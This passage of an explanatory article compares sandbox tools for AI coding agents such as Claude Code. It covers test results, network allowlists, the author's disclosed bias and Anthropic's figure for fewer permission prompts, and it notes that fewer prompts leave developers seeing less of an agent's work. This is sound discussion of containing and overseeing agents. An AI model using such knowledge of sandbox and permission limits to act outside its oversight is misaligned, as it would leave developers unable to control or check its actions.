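| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

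A sixth tool, VibeBox, met the criteria, but Prasakis couldn't get it to work on either of two Macs.

In one test, all five tools failed to notify programs in the sandbox when someone edited a file on the host. A development server that normally reloads after each edit may therefore keep showing the old version unless it regularly checks the files itself.

Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel tie only because every test has equal weight. SideKernel gained points for copying text and pasting images between the Mac and a Claude session. It lost one because it can't limit the network to chosen sites, which matters more for protection against compromised packages. SideKernel can block everything except Claude's own server, but `npm install` needs the registry, so the developer has to open the whole internet to run it, while Docker's allowlist can admit only the registry.

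Prasakis built SideKernel, one of the tested products, and ran all the tests, and acknowledges the bias. Fixed pass criteria and published definitions help, but the choice of tests still favours the features SideKernel was designed to provide. The tests measure convenience and include no attempts to break out of a sandbox, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review. It supports only Claude Code, and because its guest runs Linux, it can't test native Mac applications.

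### Fewer permission prompts

A sandbox also saves effort, because the agent no longer has to ask about every command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. At that rate, a developer who had been answering 50 prompts a day would see 8, and would be more likely to read them.

Anthropic reported this reduction in prompts when it announced the feature, and gives no details of how it measured it. A large reduction is believable, since most of an agent's commands only read files, run tests or change the project, but the number of prompts doesn't measure safety.

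The figure comes from Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which uses bubblewrap or Seatbelt and therefore shares the host's kernel, so most of the reduction in prompts doesn't require a virtual machine. Moving to a microVM and turning prompts off would spare that developer at most the remaining 8 prompts a day, and would require the set-up work that Prasakis's respondents complained about.

With fewer prompts, the developer also sees less of what the agent does. In Docker's May article, a developer describes letting Claude Code rewrite hundreds of a blog's files, judging the work by the site's appearance and performance scores, and never opening `.git/hooks`. The agent ran directly on the laptop, but those files would also have gone unread if it had run in a microVM with a shared project folder.
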